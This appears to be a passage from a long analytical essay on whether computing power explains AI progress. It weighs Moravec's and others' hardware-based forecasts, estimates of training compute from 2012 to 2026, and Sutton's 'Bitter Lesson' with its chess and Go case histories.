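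This credits Moravec with a schedule that is hard to match to his own scale. Moravec described the 1-MIPS machines that AI researchers used before 1990 as having "barely insect power", so insect-level hardware was already old by the 2010s. A "sub-human system" is also a much looser target than a home computer with the power of a human brain. Elsewhere in the essay, Branwen acknowledged that he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did.

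Carl Shulman, who studies AI forecasting, gave a more careful verdict in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), a post attacking forecasts based on the brain's computing power. Shulman thought Moravec's methods looked pretty good given how hard the problem was. He granted that AI was years behind Moravec's dates, and that a slowdown in the price-performance of computing had surprised both Moravec and Kurzweil. But he credited Moravec with roughly locating the boom, which was using a lot of compute and had arrived at about the right scale. He also argued that compute deserves most of a forecaster's attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while the human labour applied to AI had grown by only a few.

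Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, found a gap in this last step. Even a constant number of researchers keeps producing new algorithms, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in ideas. Shulman replied that experiments and statistical studies could separate the two contributions, and that their results tended to show a larger one from hardware. His case therefore rests on those studies more than on the timing of the boom.

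A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, archived under the title *Hans Moravec*, calls Moravec's hardware projection almost exactly right, because computers reached in 2008 the level he had projected for 2010. It calls his brain estimate of 10¹³ FLOP/s "pretty close", but notes that human-level AI did not appear in 2010. The comparison is with Ajeya Cotra's later figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is itself an estimate. The passage says this hundredfold gap delays the date by only a few years, but at one doubling every 18 months, closing it would take ten. The praise for the hardware projection is compatible with Shulman's remark about a slowdown if the praise refers to the largest machines and the remark to how much computing power a fixed sum buys.

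In late 2025 the computer-vision researcher Samuel Albanie named this reading the "Compute Theory of Everything" in *Reflections on 2025*. He had spent months at Oxford designing specialised network architectures, until in early 2021 a simpler system with far more training compute beat them. He then found Moravec's 1976 essay. He considers the opening sentence of the 1998 paper vindicated, which says that AI performance tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. From this he inferred that AI was not approaching a plateau, because much larger computing clusters were on the way.

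Moravec's sentence compares two rates, so testing it requires a unit of performance, and Albanie's letter supplies one. The research organisation METR estimates the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The best result was roughly 5 minutes in early 2024 and 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, with wide error margins. That is almost six doublings in about two years, or one every four months. The fastest hardware trend Moravec reported was one doubling a year. Researchers also spent more on computing in those years, which may explain part of the difference. Another measure of ability would give a different rate, and Moravec's sentence is too loose for the record to confirm it.

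| Writer | Hardware trend | Brain estimate | Date | Methods lacked only power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dettmers, 2015 | out of date | far too low | rejected | yes, for deep learning |
| Branwen, 2020 | holding up | not tested | holding up, for sub-human systems | yes |
| Shulman, 2021 | slower than expected | roughly the right region | years late | partly; labour and time also count |
| *Hans Moravec* | almost exactly right | close to a later estimate | missed, if the date was 2010 | not discussed |
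| Albanie, 2025 | expects large further growth | not tested | not tested | yes |

### The inference in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument from the revival to a date for human-level AI. Put together, it has six premises:

1. Before 2012, some forecasters said that AI would advance once computing power became plentiful.
2. Computing power suitable for neural networks became plentiful around 2010.
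3. Neural networks, including designs from the 1980s, succeeded soon afterwards.
4. This timing would be unlikely unless a shortage of compute had been holding them back.
5. Whatever held AI back before 2012 will also set its pace from there to human level.
6. The brain's computing power tells us roughly how much compute human-level AI needs.

The conclusion is that hardware trends show when human-level AI will arrive.

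Premises 1 to 3 are mostly secure. Moravec made the general prediction, although he expected other methods to succeed and called neural networks a fad. Premise 3 omits that large labelled datasets arrived in the same years as the graphics cards, which is a problem for premise 4.

Premise 5 is an extrapolation, and Branwen's later account contains a counterexample, in which researchers had compute throughout but at first lacked a method. In the 2024 *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen recalled thinking that he had overestimated progress after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Large projects in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, had "fizzled out" on hard problems outside simulated games. By his account, they recovered once researchers learned to train a general model on existing data first and then add a little reinforcement learning.

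The revival does not test premise 6, because its systems were so small. AlexNet had 630 million connections, each needing one multiplication and one addition per image. At ten images per second, the rate in Moravec's retina calculation, it would perform about 13 billion operations per second, roughly one eight-thousandth of his 1998 estimate for the brain. Its success could not show whether human-level ability arrives at the amount he estimated, at a hundredth of it or at a thousand times that amount.

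### How far the timing supports premise 4

Bayes' rule gives a simple way to measure what the timing is worth. For two hypotheses A and B and some evidence E,

odds of A over B after seeing E = odds before × P(E given A) / P(E given B).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is large, the evidence strongly favours A, and if it is near 1, the evidence hardly matters.

Suppose the boom could have begun in any of the fifty years from 1970 to 2019, and that someone had predicted that compute would become plentiful in 2008, the date Dean gave in hindsight. The evidence is that the boom began between 2008 and 2012. The probabilities below are illustrative.

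- If compute was irrelevant, every year is equally likely, and the chance of hitting those five years is 5/50, or 0.1.
- If compute sets the date, methods and data follow quickly once the hardware is there. Allowing for some delays, the chance is perhaps 0.8.
- If compute, data and ideas were jointly needed, the data and the ideas must also be ready by 2012. Giving each a chance of 0.7, independently of the other, makes the combined chance about 0.5.

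Someone who started with a one-third probability on each hypothesis would end with about 7% on "irrelevant", 57% on "compute sets the date" and 36% on "jointly needed". The timing favours "compute sets the date" over "irrelevant" by 8 to 1, and "jointly needed" over "irrelevant" by 5 to 1. It favours "compute sets the date" over "jointly needed" by only 1.6 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

Even the slight evidence for compute alone disappears once datasets are considered. The ImageNet contest began in 2010, two years before AlexNet won it. If data was also needed, we should expect the boom to follow soon after a large dataset appeared, whereas this timing would be a coincidence if compute alone set the date. If the dataset's recent arrival is twice as likely under joint need, the ratio of 1.6 to 1 becomes 0.8 to 1, slightly in favour of joint need. Other reasonable numbers would favour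 compute alone again, so the timing can't settle the question.

The comparison with irrelevance is also weaker than 8 to 1, because nobody had fixed the window beforehand. Computing power grew throughout the period, so a boom in any year would have come when compute was more plentiful than ever. A writer who decides afterwards that the level reached around 2008 was "enough" is describing the date of the boom rather than predicting it. Direct evidence, such as the training times that Cireşan and colleagues reported, is better support for the claim that compute was necessary than the timing is.

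If Branwen is right, there is little difference between saying that the revival needed both ideas and compute and saying that compute determined when it happened. In the interview he said that researchers find good methods largely by trial and error, and that a small change in a network's design or training settings can decide whether it works at all. Someone who has enough compute for only a few runs will probably see failure and give up, while someone with more can keep trying until a version works and then simplify it. He gave the example of residual networks, which let signals skip over layers. He said researchers published the idea in 1988, but at a scale too small to matter, and it became important only in 2015. If compute produces ideas in this way, the need for ideas doesn't cause a separate delay.

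This is the strongest argument for the timing claim, and it extends Moravec's answer to McCarthy about slow experiments. But like Legg's argument, it doesn't establish a rate of discovery. The 2015 success came three years after AlexNet, and the reinforcement-learning projects had to wait for a different method despite having plenty of compute.

In his 2020 essay, Branwen also describes a delay with a different cause. GPT-3 used only about twice the estimated training compute of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind system that learned Go. Google's laboratories had the hardware, budgets and people to build something similar, he wrote, but did not believe in scaling. He quotes a similar point from Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders, who said that the ideas existed but that labelled data, compute and the "conviction" that combining them would work were missing. Branwen concluded that the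 limiting factor was "less hardware than human". If that is right, the date such a system arrived depended on who was willing to spend the money. Such a delay may last only a few years, which matters much more to a forecast of a specific year, such as 2029, than to one that spans half a century.

### Choosing the forecasters afterwards

Some of those who credit Moravec and Kurzweil are former sceptics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had thought the compute thesis, which he associated with Kurzweil, was one of the stupidest he had ever heard. In a comment reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?* (2022), he recalled explaining that computing cycles are not "magical pixie dust", and that working out what to do with them might take centuries or even millennia. He admitted he had completely failed to predict the deep learning revolution. Branwen says he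 found the same argument ludicrous in the mid-2000s.

Such admissions carry some weight, because a forecast that comes true when informed people thought it absurd deserves more credit than one that everybody shared. But readers chose which forecasters to credit after the fact, picking those whose predictions fit what happened.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Imagine twenty forecasters who each pick one of five decades at random for a breakthrough in AI. Each has a one-in-five chance of being right, so about four will succeed by luck, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

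1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99.

Finding a forecaster who named the right decade is therefore almost no evidence for that forecaster's method. A more useful test compares the share of people using the method who were right with the share among everyone else.

Aaronson stopped short of endorsing Kurzweil. In *On being wrong about AI*, he wrote that hardly anyone foresaw the rise of neural networks after 2012, and that the few who did, notably Kurzweil, also made predictions so precise, such as a singularity around 2045, that he doubted any sound method lay behind them. He added that even in hindsight he knew of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. The precision of the 2045 date doesn't refute the reasoning behind Kurzweil's other forecasts, but it is a reason to check that reasoning before crediting the forecasts that came true.

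Defenders and critics can also choose whichever of a single forecaster's dates suits them. Yudkowsky's post opens by saying that Moravec projected human-level AI for around 2010, which would make him plainly wrong. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed to a section of *Mind Children* headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028. Branwen argued that Moravec had forecast only when the hardware would be cheap, and that serious research could begin only then. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have revised a failing argument between 1988 and 1998. The forecast failed long ago if the date was 2010, is still open if it was 2028, and on Branwen's reading never gave a date for human-level AI.

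Selection also affects the conversion stories. Albanie thinks engineers come to believe in compute when scale overturns a field they know well, and he came from computer vision, one of the first fields where this happened. Researchers in fields where larger models had disappointed would have no such story to write. Repetition also makes the view seem better supported without adding evidence. *The Compute Theory of Everything*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, took up Albanie's phrase and called Moravec's essays seminal, but this is not a judgement independent of Albanie's.

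The general record of trend forecasting doesn't settle the matter either. In *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one commenter calls the record of extending trend lines "pretty shaky". Another calls it pretty good and cites Moore's law, American economic output and solar panels, but all three examples are famous because the trend lasted. Yudkowsky distinguishes foreseeing an invention from predicting when it will arrive. He argues that people foresaw aircraft and nuclear weapons, but almost nobody predicted they would arrive in 1903 and 1945, and two years before each arrived, some experts still thought it was fifty years away.

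Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the brain-based forecasts by asking what critics would compare them with. He thought they had fared relatively well against the alternatives, and that Moravec's view looked more reasonable in hindsight than Yudkowsky's views ten years later. This is the right kind of test because it compares forecasting methods instead of looking for individuals who were right. It requires a list of past forecasts that includes the forgotten ones.

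In the same discussion, Kokotajlo linked to a partial list, a dataset of predictions collected by the research group AI Impacts. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, noted that its data are fairly good only from 1994 onwards, and that the median prediction since then has placed human-level AI about 35 years ahead. Someone in the mid-1990s who knew nothing about hardware and gave the usual answer would therefore have said about 2030. In 1988 Moravec gave a date of 2028, 40 years ahead, and in 1998 he forecast brain-level home computers before 2030, about 30 years ahead. Both are close to the usual distance, so even if human-level AI arrives on time, the date alone will not show that his method was better than giving the usual answer.

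## Measurements of training compute since 2012

The case for Moravec described so far rests mainly on when deep learning took off, which doesn't show how much computation the new systems used or how quickly that amount grew. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, a blog post estimating the training compute of well-known systems since 2012.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" named three factors behind progress in AI: better algorithms, data and compute. It measured compute because compute is "unusually quantifiable", while the other two are hard to track. It added that in many areas more compute seemed to improve performance predictably. But being easy to measure doesn't make compute the most important of the three factors.

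In "AI and Compute", Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez counted the compute used to train a single model, because they thought this would track the power of the best models more closely than the speed of one chip or the size of the largest data centre. Moravec had forecast a different quantity, the speed needed to run a finished mind.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

When a paper describes a network fully, anyone can count the operations. The total is

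multiply-add pairs per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data.

Each pair counts as two operations, and the 3 is there because the backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. For AlexNet, Amodei and Hernandez used 750 million pairs per image, 1.2 million images and 90 passes:

750 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

Their own total is slightly lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁷, probably because of rounding. Using the 630 million connections reported in the AlexNet paper would lower the result by about a sixth.

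When a paper leaves out details of the network, the hardware gives another estimate:

number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Amodei and Hernandez usually assumed 33% for GPUs. AlexNet trained for about 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, on two cards with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second each:

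2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

They reported their results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. They estimated AlexNet's training compute at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 from chip time. The agreement is reassuring because the two calculations share almost no inputs. The two methods agreed less well for other systems. For a Google system that searched automatically for good network designs, the estimates were 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days.

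Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. A threefold error is about one and a half doublings, which is small compared with the growth they found.

### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

They found that AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) had used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, and that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, put AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Dividing that by the two AlexNet estimates gives about 320,000 and 340,000, so 300,000 is a fair rounding. The doubling time is also consistent. A factor of 300,000 is 18.2 doublings, or one every 3.35 months over the 61 months between the ImageNet contest of September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero. At 3.4 months per doubling, compute grows more than elevenfold in a year.

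Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of this growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them, though faster chips also contributed. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results they examined used between one and eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, with diminishing returns from splitting the training data among more chips. Larger batches, automated searches over network designs and Google's specialised chips then increased the number of chips a project could use productively.

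Training compute grew mainly because spending rose. Carey cited estimates that the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. At those rates, computation would have become 3 to 19 times cheaper over 61 months, so the cost of the largest training run must have grown at least 16,000-fold. Someone who in 2012 had correctly predicted the price of computing power, the trend Moravec based his dates on, would still have missed nearly all of the growth in training compute over the next five years.

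Growth that depends on rising spending must eventually slow, and Carey estimated when this would happen. If compute grows tenfold in just under a year while its price falls at the rates above, the cost of the largest experiment grows tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. He assumed that a technology company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most $200 billion, or 1% of national output, a share comparable to the Manhattan Project's. Companies would then reach their limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government in 5 to 6. Specialised hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add 3 or 4 years.

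Carey concluded that the trend could last 3.5 to 10 years at most. He made a small mistake in combining the growth rates, which made his times 7 to 9% too long, but his conclusion still holds.

### The corrections

The growth slowed long before anyone reached Carey's limits. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) added newer systems to OpenAI's chart and found less than one doubling in the compute of the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten between 2015 and 2018. Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend would have required a run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. The shortfall grows to a few thousandfold if the 3.4-month doubling continues from AlphaGo Zero itself instead of from the trend line.

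Lyzhov estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million. That is close to Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and about 1/2,000 of what Carey thought a company could afford, so the limit on spending can't explain the pause. This fits Branwen's view that the laboratories in those years lacked belief in scaling more than they lacked hardware, though they may also have found nothing worth the money.

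Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, assembled a much larger dataset of 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, that used about 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Compute in this group doubled about every 10 months. They first picked out the group by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

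OpenAI's doubling time was about right for the years it covered. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months. When they extended the period to early 2022, the doubling time rose to 5.7 months. It would be a mistake to treat the rate measured over those five exceptional years as a lasting one.

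The AlphaGo programs had a large influence on the measured rate. DeepMind used far more compute for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero than other laboratories were using for any project. OpenAI's period ended with AlphaGo Zero, and a high outlier near the end of a period steepens the trend line. If the period had ended with Google's network-design search of early 2017, the growth from AlexNet would have been about 4,000-fold in 53 months, or one doubling every 4.4 months.

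The same two programs fall near the start of the later period, from 2016 to 2022. Sevilla and colleagues analyzed the systems that set a new record for compute in those years, with and without the two programs. Their text gives a doubling time of one year with the programs included, but their table gives 8.5 months, falling to 7.5 months without them. Leaving them out has a clearer effect on how well a straight line fits the data, raising R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, from 0.66 to 0.93. One laboratory's decision to use so much compute on Go therefore made the trend look steeper in the 2018 analysis and noisier in the 2022 one.

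These differences compound when the trend is extrapolated. At the 2018 rate of one doubling every 3.4 months, five more years would multiply training compute by about 200,000. Growth of four to five times a year, which is closer to what later studies found, would multiply it by about 1,000 to 3,000. A forecaster who relied on the 2018 rate would therefore have overestimated compute by a factor of 65 to 200 after five years.

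### Training compute before 2010 and Moravec's 1 MIPS

Moravec argued that AI progressed slowly because the power available to a single program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Sevilla and colleagues' data on 19 systems from before 2010 seem at first to contradict him, since they show training compute growing steadily and doubling every 21.3 months. At that rate, compute would grow about 120,000-fold over thirty years, though the 95% interval of 17 to 29 months allows anything from about 5,000-fold to 2 million-fold.

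Girish Sastry and colleagues had found much the same in a 2019 addendum to the OpenAI post. They estimated a doubling time of about two years between 1959 and 2012, though they claimed only order-of-magnitude accuracy for such old systems. They also found that "AI winters", periods when enthusiasm and funding collapsed, had little effect on the trend.

Both claims can be true because they concern different quantities. MIPS measures a machine's speed, whereas training compute also depends on how long the machine runs and how many machines share the work. A 1-MIPS computer executes 3.6 billion instructions in an hour and about 32 trillion in a year, so a researcher could increase training compute almost 9,000-fold by running the same computer for a year instead of an hour. Moravec was also describing AI programs in general, many of which did not learn, while Sevilla and colleagues counted only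 influential systems that learned from data.

Longer training probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Moravec's table shows typical AI machines becoming about 16 times faster between 1960 and 1986. Dividing 120,000 by 16 leaves a factor of about 7,500, which is the difference between training for an hour and training for ten months. More likely, the leading learning systems also ran on better machines than the typical AI program. Hanson had raised this possibility when he asked whose computer Moravec was measuring.

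This weakens Moravec's explanation as it applies to neural networks. If the compute used by learning systems grew roughly 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, a lack of growth can't be why neural networks disappointed in those years. They could still have had far less compute than they needed. Sevilla and colleagues' fitted trend line reaches about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP by the end of 2009, and AlexNet used more than 2,000 times as much.

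### The series in late 2026

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in its dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its general overview gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. The table compares this estimate with the earlier ones and shows how much compute would grow over five years at each rate.

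| Source | Systems and period | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | largest runs, 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | about 200,000-fold |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | headline results, 1959–2012 | about 2 years | about 6-fold |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | largest runs, 2018–2021 | more than 3 years | less than 4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | milestone systems, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | about 7-fold |
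| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | milestone systems except the very large, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | about 1,500-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | very large models, 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | about 70-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | about 3,000-fold |

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times AlexNet's total. Between AlexNet in September 2012 and Grok 4 in July 2025, compute doubled every 5.2 months on average, the same as Epoch AI's figure for the years since 2020. Growth slowed sharply within that period, from a doubling every 3.4 months up to AlphaGo Zero to one about every 8 months from there to Grok 4.

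Measured in doublings, higher spending still accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and cheaper hardware accounts for the rest. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured annual growth in compute.

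The compute used in the largest training runs can also rise while the best models use less. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's initial training would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern.

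Epoch AI's explanation was that developers had changed how they trained language models. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, and in post-training it learns to give useful answers and solve problems. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New techniques then produced "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering, and made extra post-training much more valuable.

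Epoch AI illustrated the saving with rough numbers. If a developer had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training, the new techniques could give equal performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, about a ninth of the total cost. OpenAI could have applied the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thought OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments.

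Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute of the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Some of the models trained with the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

These estimates cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. If researchers find better methods by trial and error, as Moravec and Branwen argued, the training-run estimates omit the compute that matters most to their argument.

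The estimates have also become less reliable as companies have published less. For some closed models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. It used the method to estimate GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about an eighth of its figure for Grok 4, but the analysts who compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 expected GPT-4.5 to have used only slightly less compute than Grok 4. These estimates can't be used to test whether compute explains performance, because Epoch derives them by assuming that it does.

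Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have disclosed too little for either method of estimating training compute. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run yet, on more than 100,000 GPUs. This supports Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. But OpenAI did not give the training time or utilisation, and estimates vary widely with the training time alone. If 100,000 GPUs each had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and averaged a third of that, a one-month run would take about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a six-month run about 5 × 10²⁶.

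OpenAI also said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Epoch AI had already asked how to count compute when a larger model produces training data for a smaller one, including whether to add the compute used to train the larger model. When models are trained in these ways, even a company that published everything would have to decide what to count as training compute.

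Researchers can still estimate a company's spending or computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. That is twice what Carey thought a company could spend on one experiment, but it covers all of Anthropic's computing. Such totals set an upper limit on the size of a training run but don't show its actual size.

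A newer version of Carey's limit concerns the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that the leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips because they started with a small share of it. Once their share is large, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can produce more chips. In late 2026, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of training compute.

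### Why the curve cannot show what caused the progress

Epoch AI says on its dashboard that the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale". Compute has grown a lot, but the same growth can support the opposite reading. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel pointed out that if people had been underestimating how fast compute was growing, they had also been overestimating how much progress each unit of compute produced. He compared AI with the pharmaceutical industry, where research spending has grown exponentially while drug discovery has not sped up. Observers of that industry treat the rising spending as a warning, and Garfinkel thought that anyone who treated AI differently should explain why.

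The growth curves for compute and test scores can't show how much of the progress came from compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. If compute grew fivefold a year and nothing else changed, each tenfold increase in compute would add 14 / log₁₀5, or about 20 points. Now suppose that better algorithms also made each operation three times as productive every year. The combined growth would be fifteenfold a year, and each tenfold increase in the combined total would add 14 / log₁₀15, or about 12 points. Both accounts fit the two curves exactly, but in the second, about 40% of the gain comes from algorithms. As long as both factors grow steadily, more years of data will not show which account is right.

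Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning techniques. Training compute did not grow correspondingly faster, which suggests that the faster progress came from new methods. However, reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer a question, and measurements of training compute leave this out.

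Compute is also hard to separate from the other two factors because they affect its growth. The formula for counting operations multiplies by the number of training examples, so a developer who doubles the dataset and keeps everything else the same also doubles the compute. Some of the growth depended on new ideas, such as methods that let researchers use hundreds of chips at once. Sevilla and colleagues attributed the very large models that began with AlphaGo to a drastic change in funding, and companies had more reason to provide that funding once deep learning had begun to work. The growth in compute after 2012 was therefore partly a result of progress in deep learning, as well as a cause of it.

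Amodei and Hernandez listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 on which GPT-3 and most later language models are built. Training it took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about 15 times as much as AlexNet but roughly 1/20,000 as much as AlphaGo Zero, from the same year. The transformer falls far below the trend on a chart of training compute, although the largest training runs of the following years depended on its design.

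## The bitter lesson and its case histories

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that methods relying on computation had repeatedly beaten rival methods throughout 70 years of AI research. Such a history might show that compute caused the progress, which a curve of training compute can't show. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, and his short essay became the best-known statement of the view that computation matters more than expertise in the subject at hand.

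### The argument

Sutton starts from the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers nevertheless work as if the computing power available to them will never grow. If it didn't, almost the only way to improve a program would be to build in what people know about the problem, such as the principles of good chess or the sounds that make up words. This always helps at first, and researchers enjoy it. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and the built-in knowledge doesn't improve with it. That knowledge may even get in the way by making the program more complicated and harder to scale up.

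Two kinds of method, search and learning, improve with more computation. Search examines many possible courses of action, and learning adjusts a program using examples or experience. Sutton argued that these general methods eventually win by a large margin, and that researchers find this bitter because they preferred the approach that lost.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what "eventually" depends on. Suppose a hand-built program starts 10 points ahead on some test and gains 2 points from each tenfold increase in compute, while a general program gains 4. The general program catches up after

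10 / (4 − 2) = 5 tenfold increases.

If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the general program takes about 25 years to pull ahead. If it gained 7 points per doubling, it would take 10 years. Sutton claims that general methods improve faster as computing power grows, but he estimates neither the rates of improvement nor the head start, so his argument gives no date for the overtaking.

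Readers often credit Sutton with a stronger claim than he made. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient network design, describes a popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need", and leaves open whether Sutton or his readers caused the misunderstanding. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an ICLR blog post, distinguishes this "hard" reading from a "soft" one, on which methods that rely on computation have historically beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. Sutton's text supports the soft reading. He wrote that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so he did not think computation was enough by itself.

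The essay also makes no forecast of human-level AI. Moravec used the same hardware trend, but he added a budget and an estimate of the brain's computing power, and Sutton offers neither. Someone could accept everything in the essay and still expect human-level AI in either 2030 or 2130.

### Chess and Go

Sutton's first case is Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997. A chess program searches through each legal move, each reply to it and so on, then scores the positions at the end of each sequence. It works backwards from those scores, assuming each player chooses their best move. Deep Blue ran this search on custom chips. Sutton recalled that most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game instead, and that they were dismayed when search won.

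The search itself depended on a clever idea called alpha-beta pruning, which skips any line of play that cannot affect the final choice because one player already has a better option elsewhere. With about 35 legal moves per position, a full search eight half-moves deep (four by each player) has to score 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, positions. At 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue would have needed about three hours for that. If the program examines the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning cuts the number to about 3 million, which takes 15 milliseconds. Sutton's argument leaves room for ideas like this one. He contrasts general methods with knowledge of a subject, and alpha-beta pruning works for many other games and contains no knowledge of chess.

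Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Michael Nielsen, a science writer and self-described non-expert in AI, pointed out that it scored positions using roughly 8,000 features. Many came from experts' analysis of games that its predecessors had lost. One applied to a rook behind a pawn when the pawn could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have had if unblocked, and its designers thought this feature was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen reasonably called the system a hybrid of expert knowledge and massive search.

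DeepMind's later program AlphaZero fits Sutton's account better. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Nielsen guessed that Deep Blue would have easily beaten such a system in 1997, and the compute estimates support him. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 performed about 10¹² operations per second and would have needed around 5,000 years to train AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, so anyone who wanted to beat Kasparov that year was right to build in chess knowledge.

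Sutton's second case is Go, where he saw the same pattern 20 years later. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo instead learned a value function, a neural network that estimates the chance of winning from a given position. Another network picked out the moves worth examining. In self-play, the program repeatedly plays against itself and adjusts its networks according to who won, so computation produces the training data.

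In 2025 Sutton called AlphaGo "merely a scaling up" of TD-Gammon, Gerry Tesauro's earlier program that learned backgammon, but he added that AlphaGo also introduced an innovation in search. AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which suit a game played on a grid, and its first version began by imitating strong human players. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and became stronger. This is the best support for Sutton among the four cases, although DeepMind redesigned the network at the same time.

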